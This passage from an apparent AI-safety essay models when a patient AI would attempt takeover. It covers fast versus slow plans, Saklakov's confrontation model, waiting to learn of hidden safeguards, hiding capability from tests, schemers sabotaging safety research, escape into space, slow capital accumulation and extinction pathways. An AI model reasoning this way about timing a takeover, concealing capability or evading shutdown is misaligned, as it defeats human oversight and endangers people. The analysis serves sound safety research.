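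The third premise holds only if progress in AI helps the system that is waiting, or a successor with the same goal. A model's weights stay the same after release unless somebody retrains it, so the progress may instead go into its successors, its rivals and the tools for monitoring it. The model's chance of success may then fall from year to year, and if it does, the model has no reason to wait, however low the loss rate. The rising curve fits Yampolskiy's imagined system better, because that system gathers resources and trust over time. The curve could also fit a series of models with one shared goal.

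### A fast plan against a slow method

The same reasoning applies to a choice of method. Suppose a fast plan succeeds today with probability *p*₁, and a slow method that the agent could also start today succeeds after *T* years with probability *p*₂. The slow method is better if *p*₂ × e^(−*sT*) is greater than *p*₁, that is, if

*p*₂/*p*₁ > e^(*sT*).

Suppose a fast plan has a 40 per cent chance of working and a slow method has a 90 per cent chance after 300 years. The ratio of these chances is 2.25, so *s* has to be below about 0.27 per cent a year. Making the slow method certain to work would raise this limit only to about 0.31 per cent. Lowering the fast plan's chance makes more difference, as the table shows for a slow method with a 90 per cent chance.

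| Length of the slow method | Highest *s* if the fast plan has a 40% chance | Highest *s* if the fast plan has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.1% | 22% |
| 50 years | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| 100 years | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 300 years | 0.27% | 0.73% |
| 1,000 years | 0.08% | 0.22% |

These limits apply when the whole benefit comes at the end. If a slow method gives the agent part of what it wants along the way, such as control over a growing share of industry, the agent can tolerate a higher loss rate.

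In this comparison, the risk of discovery can go into the chance of success or into *s*, but not into both. Suppose the 300-year method has a 90 per cent chance of working if nobody discovers it, people have a 0.2 per cent chance of discovering it each year, and the agent loses nothing else by waiting. The plan has a 55 per cent chance of staying secret for 300 years, so its overall chance of success is about 49 per cent, which beats the fast plan's 40 per cent. Applying an *s* of 0.2 per cent to that 49 per cent, to account for the yearly hazard, would count the same risk twice. The result would be 27 per cent, which wrongly makes the fast plan look better.

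### An agent that acts now or never

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models when an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities or better, would overpower the people who can shut it down. He concludes that it would do so at once or not at all, which appears to contradict the idea that a patient agent would wait.

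The agent in the model receives one unit of reward per time step while it runs, and it discounts later rewards by the factor γ. At each step people shut it down with probability *h*, after which it receives nothing. If it always cooperates, its expected total is

1 + γ(1 − *h*) + γ²(1 − *h*)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − *h*)).

The agent can instead confront people, at a one-off cost of *C*. The attempt always succeeds, the rewards resume at the next step, and nobody can shut the agent down again. Confrontation is therefore worth

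γ/(1 − γ) − *C*.

With γ at 0.99 and *h* at 1 per cent, cooperation is worth 50.25 and confrontation is worth 99 − *C*, so the agent gains 48.75 − *C* by confronting people. It would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a risk of 1 per cent per step.

In this model, patience makes an agent more dangerous straight away. As γ approaches 1, the value of confrontation grows without limit, while the value of cooperation approaches only 1/*h*, which is 100 units when *h* is 1 per cent. The agent doesn't need much patience to prefer confrontation. With the same *h*, and if confrontation costs nothing, any γ above about 0.91 is enough, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 11 steps. An agent with a γ of 0.5 would leave people alone even if they had a 50 per cent chance of shutting it down at every step. Saklakov represents an aligned agent by making *C* so large that confrontation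 is never the better choice.

The hazard *h* makes waiting risky and is also the agent's only reason to fight. If *h* were zero, the agent would lose one step's reward as well as *C* by fighting. It wants only to keep the reward it already receives, whereas Turner's theorem-prover would have a motive to take people's resources even if nobody threatened to switch it off.

The now-or-never result follows from comparing confrontation now with confrontation one step later. Let *V* be the value of confrontation. An agent that delays by one step gets 1 unit now and has a 1 − *h* chance of still being there to confront people later, so delaying is worth 1 + γ(1 − *h*)*V*. This is more than *V* only if *V* is less than 1/(1 − γ(1 − *h*)), the value of never confronting anyone. The numbers are the same at every step, so an agent that prefers to delay once will keep delaying forever.

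Saklakov acknowledges that this depends on a fixed cost and certain success, and that his analysis would become more complex if waiting lowered the cost or raised the chance of success. Under the timing rule, an agent already certain to succeed has no reason to delay, because its chance of success can't grow.

Saklakov's example gives a different result if the agent's chance of success improves with time. Suppose γ is still 0.99, *h* is still 1 per cent and confrontation itself carries no penalty, but it succeeds with a probability of only 50 per cent today and 90 per cent in ten steps' time, and failure leaves the agent with nothing. Acting today is then worth 49.5, slightly less than the 50.25 from permanent cooperation. If the agent cooperates for ten steps and then acts, its expected reward is about 9 units during the wait and about 73 from the attempt, or 82 altogether, which is more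 than either option Saklakov compares. His conclusion holds for a system that is already sure to win, but the same γ gives a weaker system a reason to cooperate for the time being.

### Waiting to find out more

Waiting can also be worthwhile when the average chance of success doesn't rise. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this reasoning standard in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that builds a factory can't get its money back if demand collapses. By building now, it gives up the option of deciding later with better information, which has value just as a financial option does. The firm should therefore build now only if the expected return exceeds the cost of the factory by at least the value of that option.

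A takeover attempt is close to an extreme case, because a system that waits can still make an attempt later, while a failed attempt would probably reveal its aims for good. Suppose a system thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its operators have a hidden way of stopping it. An attempt would succeed 10 per cent of the time if they have one and 90 per cent if they don't, so the overall chance of success is 50 per cent. Suppose also that the system values a successful takeover at 1 and continued honest work at 0.3, and that in ten years it will learn whether the hidden way exists.

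Acting now is worth 0.50. If the system waits, it can attempt a takeover only where no hidden safeguard exists and otherwise keep working, which is worth ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.60. Waiting is better if *s* is below about 1.8 per cent a year, even if the system ignores anything it might gain during the ten years. If honest work were worth nothing to the system, the information would be worthless too, because the system would attempt a takeover whatever it learned. If it could learn the truth only by probing its operators' defences, the risk that the search would expose it would have to be included in the hazard.

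Uncertainty about how much is lost by waiting can have a similar effect. *On the Tree-Cutting Problem under Interest Rate and Forest Value Uncertainty* (2003) applies Wicksell's problem to a forest when both its value and the interest rate change unpredictably. A more volatile interest rate raises the threshold for felling. For a waiting machine, *s* plays the role of the interest rate, so a machine that couldn't predict its future hazard might hold out for better odds than the simple rule requires. The analogy is loose, because a forest owner can check interest rates every day, but a machine may learn little about its hazard until somebody shuts it down.

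### Waiting for ever

If *s* is exactly zero, the rule gives no date for the curve in the illustration. The chance of success is about 99.996 per cent after 200 years and slightly higher after 201, so an agent that always prefers the better chance never acts and so never succeeds.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the same trap under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent may take a holiday of *l* days after working for √*l* days in a row, and it earns one unit of reward per day of holiday. If it knows that it will live for 10,100 days, it does best to work for the first 100 and take the other 10,000 off. If it instead alternated two days of work with four days off, it would get only about 6,700 days of holiday.

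The longer the agent's life, the longer it should work before stopping. If its life has no end, it can always get a longer holiday by waiting, so it never stops working and its total reward is zero. Hutter notes that postponing the holiday according to lifespan is optimal for any finite life and becomes the worst possible behaviour only when the life is infinite. Discounting future rewards also prevents endless delay. An agent that planned a single stretch of work and holiday and discounted by 1 per cent a day would work for 19 days and then take 361 off.

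This differs from the failure of Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which never collected its reward because its short planning window kept moving. Hutter's immortal agent looks as far ahead as possible and never changes its mind. It fails because each postponement leads to a better plan, so there is no best one.

Discounting is not always enough to make an agent stop waiting. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, a study of decision problems that might defeat even a very intelligent system, gives an example that involves no uncertainty.

 

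The agent in this 2020 paper owns a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step and needs a fixed amount of upkeep. It can empty the reservoir once or keep it for another step. With an infinite horizon it always keeps the reservoir, so it maintains it for ever and gets nothing back. Discounting by 10 per cent a step wouldn't help, because the reservoir grows much faster than that. A probability can't keep doubling, so an agent that only wants to succeed once won't wait for ever if *s* is above zero, but an agent whose prize can grow without limit might.

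### The button that nobody presses

An agent can also wait forever when waiting brings no improvement. Suppose the telescope program's comet returns every month without end, the lens is already clean, and every visit offers the same chance of a sharp picture. Taking the picture tonight is as good as taking it next month, so the program's goal gives it no reason to prefer either. The same will be true every month, so the program may never take the picture.

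Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, turn this into a puzzle called the *procrastination paradox*, about an agent that trusts its own later reasoning. Its goal is for somebody to press a button at some time, and it doesn't care when. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will still get pressed eventually. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can do nothing now. Each later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

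The agent delays because it mistakenly relies on a chain of promises, not because it is weak-willed. Each promise depends on the next, and none depends on an actual press. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general problem, in which agents that trust their future selves without a reason can put tasks off for ever while remaining consistent.

The paradox has a precise counterpart in mathematical logic. Suppose each version of an agent reasons with a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules of proof), and each theory proves the next one sound, meaning that everything the next one proves is true. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if such a series is infinite and its theories include ordinary arithmetic, they can't all be true of the ordinary counting numbers, even if they are free of contradictions. In the button story,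 the agents can prove that the button is pressed at some step, although it isn't pressed at step 1, step 2 or any other step one could count to.

An agent that uses standard mathematics behaves better because it can't justify trusting its later self. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that a later self using the same theory will be right. It therefore can't justify leaving the button to that later self, and it presses the button if pressing is its default action. But Fallenstein and Soares show that the same agent can't justify even obviously safe changes to its own code, since these also require trust in a later self.

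One partial remedy is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory, which its predecessor can prove sound. An agent that starts seven levels up can then approve only seven successive rewrites of itself. Another remedy allows endless rewrites, but only if the agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the paradox. The Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless series of agents, each with access to an imaginary device that reports the probabilities of what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. An agent has to press the button only if the reported probability of a later press is below 1. The device can consistently report that a later press is certain while no agent ever presses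 the button.

A commenter on the post points out that this can happen only if the series has no last member. In a finite universe, the last agent has nobody left to rely on, so it presses. Discounting also removes the problem, because a sufficiently late press is then worth almost nothing. Another commenter doubts that the paradox matters in practice, because infinite situations seem very unlikely and many methods of reasoning fail in them.

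Even with a pure time preference of zero, a machine on Earth would face some hazard, such as the risk that somebody will switch it off. Once it allows for any such risk, it is no longer indifferent between dates, as the button agent is. If its chance of success isn't rising and waiting carries even a one-in-a-billion risk of loss each year, the best time to act is today. A designer therefore couldn't count on perfect patience to keep a dangerous machine idle for ever.

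## How patience changes dealings with people and rival systems

The timing rule assumes that nobody else tries to influence how a system's chance of success changes over time. In practice, people and rival systems would respond to what a patient system does and to what they expect it to do later. Patience can then make agreement easier, but can also give one side a reason to attack.

### What patience is worth in a negotiation

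In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two sides would divide a prize if delay made it worth less to both of them. One side proposes a split. The other accepts it or makes a counter-proposal in the next round, and they continue until they agree. Each round of delay multiplies the prize's value by δ₁ for the first side and by δ₂ for the second, where δ (delta) is a discount factor like γ.

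Let *x* be the share that the first side keeps when it makes the proposal, and *y* the share that the second side keeps when its turn comes. The second side can get *y* by waiting one round, which is worth δ₂*y* to it today, so it accepts that amount and nothing less. The first side therefore keeps *x* = 1 − δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives

*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

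If the patient side has a discount factor of 0.999 and the impatient side has one of 0.95, the patient side gets 0.05/0.05095, or about 98 per cent, when it makes the first offer. Going first hardly matters, because the impatient side would still get only 2 per cent if it opened the bargaining. The patient side doesn't have to wait for its share, because the impatient side knows how much it would lose in further rounds and accepts the first offer.

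An AI that expects to be replaced soon bargains badly even if it has no pure time preference, because it may be gone before a deal is reached. For example, an AI with a ρ of zero and an even chance of replacement every six months might negotiate with a company that discounts at 5 per cent a year and could get the same terms from the next model. If they exchange offers monthly, the AI gets only about 4 per cent of the amount at stake, even when it makes the first offer.

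Rubinstein's formula leaves out what each side would have if the talks failed. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a model around these outcomes in which people and AI divide resources, and treats patience as one source of an AI's bargaining power. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people, but would lose 30 per cent of its output without them, would give up at most 30 per cent of the resources to keep them working. If its bargaining power were weak, it might have to give up nearly that much. As its bargaining power approaches the maximum, people's share falls towards the larger of two amounts: what they would have after a breakdown, or the minimum that sustains their labour and institutions. Both can be less than people had before AI existed, so a patient AI could make people poorer through a peaceful agreement.

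### Keeping agreements

Patience can also make a system more trustworthy. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two sides each choose to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a side scores more by cheating, whatever the other side does.

Now suppose they play again and again, and each side cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats for ever. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

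3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

that is, if δ is at least 0.5.

An agreement of this kind depends on the parties noticing when someone breaks it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists accurate monitoring alongside patient players as a requirement for systems based on reputation. If each act of cheating is detected with probability *m*, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + *m*), so a more patient system can stay honest under weaker monitoring. With a one in ten chance of detection, δ has to be at least 0.91.

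But patience only discourages cheating if the cheat can be punished in a later round. If a system could gain permanent control by cheating once, it would get 5 in every round from then on instead of 3. The extra 2 per round is worth 4 in total at a δ of 0.5 and 200 at a δ of 0.99, so a more patient system would have more reason to cheat.

Patience matters even more if a takeover leaves the system worse off at first. Suppose the takeover is certain to succeed, but the system gets nothing during ten rounds of fighting and 5 in every round afterwards.

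| δ | Value of cooperating | Value of ordinary cheating | Value of taking control | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 | Under 0.01 | Cheat |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 2.7 | Cooperate |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 452 | Take control |

In this example, the system keeps the peace only if its δ is between 0.5 and about 0.95. A less patient system breaks its word for a quick gain, and a more patient one fights for the whole future. Uncertainty about winning would widen the peaceful range. If failure left the system with nothing, it would never fight with less than a 60 per cent chance of success, however patient it was.

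In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that people and AIs can deal with each other repeatedly. Many small trades over a long period would then be worth more to both sides than a war. In the published version, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law, which gives AIs none of these rights, leaves attack as the best strategy for each side even though both would do better in peace.

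Their proposal covers only moderately powerful AIs, because a much stronger one might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Mohseni likewise argues that the gains from trading with people disappear as an AI stops depending on them, after which the rights alone give it no reason to remain peaceful.

### Growing stronger while others watch

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division should suit both of them better. If people and an AI each had an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each would expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than that. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational opponents fight anyway. They may disagree about their chances of winning, or they may agree about everything but one side can't trust the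 other to keep a bargain after the other grows stronger.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this reasoning to AIs with broadly human abilities. He expects them to grow more powerful because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may help improve AIs. People can therefore foresee that an AI will later reopen any deal from a stronger position.

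Suppose people would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war against the AI today, but only a 20 per cent chance in ten years. War permanently destroys a fifth of the resources, and the winner keeps the rest. If each decade's resources are worth 100, people who fight now expect 64 in each of the next two decades, or 128 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most 100 in the first decade. In the second, it needs to offer only 16, which is what they would then expect from fighting. That makes 116, so people do better to attack. Both sides would prefer a permanent split that gave people two-thirds and the AI one-third, but nothing would make the AI keep a promise to honour it.

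People attack in this example because they care about the second decade. If they gave it half the weight of the first, fighting would be worth 96 and peace 108, so they would let the AI grow. A government that plans only as far as the next election is therefore less likely to attack a rising AI.

A side that is gaining strength normally does best to wait, while a rival that is losing strength has a reason to act early. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from getting the bomb. But a rising side that expects such an attack may strike first, so an AI whose prospects improve every year could still act early if people were about to stop it.

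The speed at which power shifts also matters. Goldstein cites a later paper in which Fearon argues that rational opponents may be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed why large, rapid shifts are dangerous. The declining side can always fight next year instead, so it attacks now only if it would lose more by waiting a year than the other side can give it in compensation. With the odds and war damage of the last example, and if the AI gave them everything it could in the meantime, people who discount at 3 per cent a year would tolerate a rise of up to about 1.4 percentage points a year in the AI's chance of winning. People who discount at 10 per cent would tolerate 5 points.

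Yampolskiy's account of growing dependence fits this pattern. If an AI makes people richer every year and only slightly less able to resist it, there may never be a year in which fighting it is worthwhile, even if people can see where the process leads.

An AI could also hide its growth. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by appearing weaker, whether or not its goals conflict with theirs. Mohseni finds that if highly capable AIs are fairly rare and hiding is easy enough, all of them will hide, so capability tests can't identify them. Concealment then isn't evidence of misalignment, because aligned AIs would hide too. Mohseni recommends against halting an AI based on its capability alone, since that rule rewards concealment.

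Concealment makes a preventive attack less likely but increases the other danger, that the two sides will disagree about who would win. Goldstein already thinks such disagreement unusually likely, because nobody has fought a war of this kind and scores on AI tests can't be converted into chances of victory. He also expects some people to dismiss AIs as mere tools and assume humans would certainly win.

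Some disputes are hard to settle because the settlement changes the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are whether an AI may improve itself and whether people keep a working off switch. An AI that accepted the switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, while people who gave it up would have little left to bargain with. States racing to build AI face a similar problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a state might attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence first.

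An AI that expects a stronger successor with different goals is itself the side losing power. That might lead it to strike early, but an AI without a realistic chance of winning gains little by trying. Such an AI has more reason to make an agreement with people, who also have something to fear from the successor.

### Paying an AI later

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris set out such an agreement in *Making deals with early schemers*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A *schemer* is an AI that secretly works against its developers. Their fictional example begins in March 2028 with an AI that would like to seize power but knows it would fail. It behaves well most of the time but quietly sabotages safety research. In December, the company deploys a more capable model, which eventually takes over.

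A deal with the first AI might have prevented this. The company would give money to a foundation required to serve the AI's interests. In return, the AI would show how it is misaligned, stop its sabotage and report the security flaws it has found. The foundation would hold most of the money until society had come safely through the arrival of powerful AI. Investigators could then use better tools to check from stored records whether the AI had done what it promised.

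Such a long delay makes the payment worth much less to an impatient AI. If the foundation invested $1 million for 30 years at 5 per cent a year, it would have about $4.3 million. An AI with a ρ of zero would value this in full, but an AI with a ρ of 10 per cent would value it at about $180,000 today. Even if the patient AI thought there was only a one in four chance that people would pay, it would still value the offer at over $1 million.

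The AI doesn't need to survive until the payment if its goal concerns the state of the world. The goal of Turner's theorem-prover would be served even if the foundation hired mathematicians long after the system was retired. An AI whose goal concerns only its own reward counter would need people to run it again.

Patience also makes it more attractive for the AI to wait for a better chance to take over, which is its main alternative to a deal. Deals of this kind therefore suit an AI that has no pure time preference but expects its developers to replace it soon, because it values a distant payment even though it can't expect to be around for a later takeover opportunity. Redwood Research aims the proposal at systems with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future, since a stronger system with unlimited ambitions might ignore any offer people could make.

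The AI might not believe the offer. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that developers can train false beliefs into an AI, so it may suspect that the deal is only a test. It has no legal standing to enforce a contract or defend its property, and a company can't commit future governments to paying it. Even money held by a foundation with honest trustees might not be safe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could credibly promise to limit its AI development, warns that a party with powerful AI might be able to steal back money it had placed with a third party.

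People also have reasons to distrust AIs. An AI's goals may change between conversations or over time, so the system that agrees to a deal may not be the one that has to honour it. People can check a security flaw at once, but they can't quickly verify a promise never to attempt a takeover. AI progress could also be so fast that a deal is both useful and affordable only briefly.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors quick, irreversible payments in exchange for things people can check immediately. Such trades require much less trust, but they lose most of the advantage of dealing with a patient AI.

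AIs may find it easier to trust each other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people can't make. If so, two rival systems could settle the sort of dispute that would lead to war between an AI and people, possibly at people's expense.

### Leaving Earth instead of fighting

In Saklakov's model, an AI either accepts the risk of shutdown or fights to remove it. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) adds a third choice, in which the AI cooperates with people while gradually building an independent industry in space. Machines don't need air or mild temperatures, and Mars, for example, has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and metals, though Potapov doesn't claim it is the best site. He considers such a project nearly feasible over several decades to a century, given much better robots.

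At first, the machines in space would depend on Earth for precision parts and specialised tools. A war at this stage would cut off their supplies, so the AI would have a strong reason to cooperate. As its factories became able to make more of their own parts, people would lose the ability to shut it down, without the AI having to defeat anyone. Saklakov found that far-sighted agents have the strongest incentive to fight, but Potapov argues that far-sightedness can also favour cooperation if cooperation is the faster way to independence.

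The argument is qualitative, but the earlier rule for comparing a fast plan with a slow method shows how patient the AI would have to be. If a takeover today had a 50 per cent chance of success, and peaceful departure had a 90 per cent chance of giving the AI what it wants after 60 years, departure would be better if *s* was below about 1 per cent a year. A present model facing replacement within months wouldn't meet this condition, but an AI that people were content to keep running for decades might.

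People would have to allow the move, and the reasoning about shifting power gives them cause to hesitate, because they would slowly lose the ability to shut the AI down. Potapov acknowledges that people may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to show that it won't turn on them later. He expects an independent AI to have less reason for conflict, because it would no longer fear shutdown or need Earth's resources.

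This holds if the rest of the solar system can meet the AI's needs. If its goal has no upper limit, Earth's resources remain worth taking, and by then people would have lost most of their power to resist. Potapov doesn't claim that independence would make an AI benevolent, and he leaves its later treatment of people as an alignment problem.

### Owning more each year

A patient system could also gain power by saving. In 1928 Ramsey suggested that if people differ in how much they discount the future, the most patient would eventually own all the capital. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for an economy in a steady state. In his model, the interest rate equals the discount rate, ρ, of the most patient household. Every other household would rather spend now than save at that rate, so it ends up with no capital and lives on its wages.

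The process would be slow at first. In a common simplified model, where investors live off their capital alone, the more patient investor's holdings grow faster than the other's by roughly the difference between their values of ρ. Suppose an AI with a ρ close to zero began with a thousandth of the world's capital and everyone else had a ρ of 3 per cent. The AI would own half after about 230 years, or after about 690 years if everyone else had a ρ of 1 per cent.

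This kind of accumulation doesn't require deception or force, but it does require some way for an AI to hold property, which Salib and Goldstein's proposal would provide. Rights that discourage an AI from seizing power quickly could therefore help a patient AI acquire it slowly and legally.

Becker's result depends on the strong assumptions that households last forever, have fixed discount rates, face no risk and can't borrow against future wages. An AI that expected to lose its savings would have less reason to save, as Yaari's mortal consumers do. Competition among AIs might also depend less on patience than on how much each one keeps for itself. Mohseni considers a population in which AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An AI that leaves a tenth of its resources to people spreads more slowly than a selfish one that keeps everything, unless monitors take more than a tenth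 from the selfish AIs on average. Catching a quarter of them and taking half of what each one has would be enough. But if the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as selfish AIs spread. With these numbers, selfish AIs take over once they make up more than a fifth of the population.

Becker's model also assumes that owners keep what they own. English monasteries were about as patient as human owners get, holding land for centuries on behalf of communities that expected to last for ever, but Henry VIII took it from them within a few years.

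## Whether a catastrophe could be carried out over centuries

The fourth premise holds that a patient AI could avoid the fate of the English monasteries and complete a plan lasting centuries. How hard this would be depends on whether people can still find and reverse the plan or have already lost control, so that the AI no longer has to hide. A slow catastrophe could also result from many separate decisions, without any plan.

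The kind of catastrophe also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from two other permanent outcomes. In an irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never rebuild a civilisation with a future. In permanent disempowerment, people may be alive and even prosperous, but they have permanently lost all meaningful influence over the future. Evidence that AI could cause one of these outcomes is not evidence that it could cause the others. Even an unprecedented disaster wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places and can adapt. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention and adaptation would both fail and why nobody would survive.

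### While people can still respond

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report from May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They based the hypothesis on people being too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted only complete extinction. Vermeer describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

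They examined three kinds of threat.

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. A war using every existing warhead would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and might rebuild.
- **Disease.** They couldn't tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, and they couldn't rule it out. A pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
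- **Deliberate interference with the climate.** Speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But the report calls more extreme interference "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", in words that The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes. The team was unsure how AI would help to bring it about.

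In all three cases, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to achieve but not impossible, and that it couldn't happen by accident. He opposes halting AI development on these grounds, and recommends measures, such as smaller nuclear arsenals and better monitoring for pandemics, that would also reduce other dangers.

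The climate scenario comes closest to a slow method. According to the report, an AI attempting it would have to hide its intentions, its actions and their effects. Hiding the effects may be hardest, because many independent scientists measure the climate and a growing effect becomes easier to measure every year.

But extra time helps people only if they can act on what they learn. Suppose that a slow method does irreversible damage after 150 years, that people have a 2 per cent chance of noticing it in any given year, and that once they notice it, they have a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. They then have a 95 per cent chance of noticing it in time, but only a 48 per cent chance of stopping it. Doubling the time to 300 years would raise their chance of stopping it to just under 50 per cent. If they instead still had 150 years but a 90 per cent chance of stopping it once they noticed, their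 overall chance would be 86 per cent.

Ozone depletion and climate change both developed slowly and in public, but ozone depletion was much cheaper to fix. In 1974, chemists warned that certain industrial chemicals could damage the ozone layer, and 13 years later governments agreed on a treaty to limit them. Governments also signed a treaty on climate change in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half.

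Warnings about an AI may be harder to act on. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* points out that there are no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. A slow method might never produce a day that looks worse than the day before. The report also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control over significant resources before anyone detects the danger. If people come to rely on AI systems to collect and interpret measurements, a hostile system could hide the effects of its actions by changing the figures.

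### After people have lost control

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to human survival, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. Its post *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, because they only have to break resistance. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any timespan. A commenter on the post adds that the AI would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years.

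Rotterdam is an imperfect comparison. The Dutch army was already losing a ground war, so the bombing only partly explains the surrender. The occupation lasted five years, until foreign armies ended it. After a worldwide loss of control, there would be nobody outside to help, which strengthens the Observatory's point. But the occupiers relied on Dutch officials, police and railway workers to run the country, and an AI that controlled people in this way would still depend on them.

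The reply weakens RAND's conclusion. An AI in control would already have the physical systems it needs and would have much less reason to deceive anyone. It would also have time to build machines that need no human maintainers. Of RAND's four requirements, only the objective would still be in doubt. Loss of control is therefore the more important threshold, although the Rotterdam comparison doesn't show how likely an AI is to cross it.

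The Observatory also objects that a far more intelligent system might use means the researchers never considered. This is possible, but no study of particular means could rule it out. Another commenter reasonably asks for at least one concrete example.

### Why an AI in control would cause extinction slowly

If people can no longer threaten an AI, it is less obvious why it would want them dead. Feeding and housing them might take only a tiny part of what it controls, and they might be useful, as Stock argues. An AI with a limited goal might not need the resources that people use.

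A patient AI with an unlimited goal has a stronger motive to stop supporting people than an impatient one, because a small permanent drain on its output matters more to it. Suppose supporting people takes 0.1 per cent of an AI's output every year. If the AI has a yearly loss rate (*s*) of 1 per cent, ending that support for ever is worth 0.1/1, or a tenth of one year's output. If *s* is 0.01 per cent, it is worth ten years' output.

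But if the AI acted quickly, it would sooner save the output it spends on supporting people. Suppose a fast method would damage factories and lose the AI 20 per cent of a year's output, while a slow one would lose it only 2 per cent but take a century, during which people would use 0.1 per cent of its output each year. For an AI with a very low *s*, the slow method would use up about 2 + (100 × 0.1), or 12 per cent of a year's output, which is less than the fast method would. If people used 0.5 per cent each year instead, the slow method would use up 52 per cent, and the AI would lose less by acting quickly.

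Any remaining chance that people could regain control would matter much more to the AI than the resources needed to support them. With an *s* of 0.01 per cent, everything the AI expects to produce is worth about 10,000 years of its present output. If people had a one-in-a-million chance each year of taking all of it away, the expected annual loss would be 1 per cent of a year's output, ten times the amount needed to support them. A patient AI would therefore want to remove even a very small threat quickly. It would choose a deliberately slow extinction only in the narrow range of cases where people used enough resources to be worth removing but had almost no chance of resisting.

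An AI in control might also cause extinction slowly without deciding to. As it built power stations and factories wherever they were most useful, people could lose farmland and clean water, just as many animals have lost their habitats to farmers who had nothing against them. People might then die out even though RAND's first requirement was not met. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly holds that in a sudden loss of control, an AI doesn't have to intend the outcome, as long as it is competent enough to carry out plans that lead to it.

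### Decline that nobody plans

A slow catastrophe could also begin without any hostile AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that steady improvements in AI could permanently remove people's influence even if no system seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Governments and companies that neglected people too badly would lose the work and money they depend on. Past tyrannies were under the same constraint and, as Kulveit and colleagues note, eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human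 needs.

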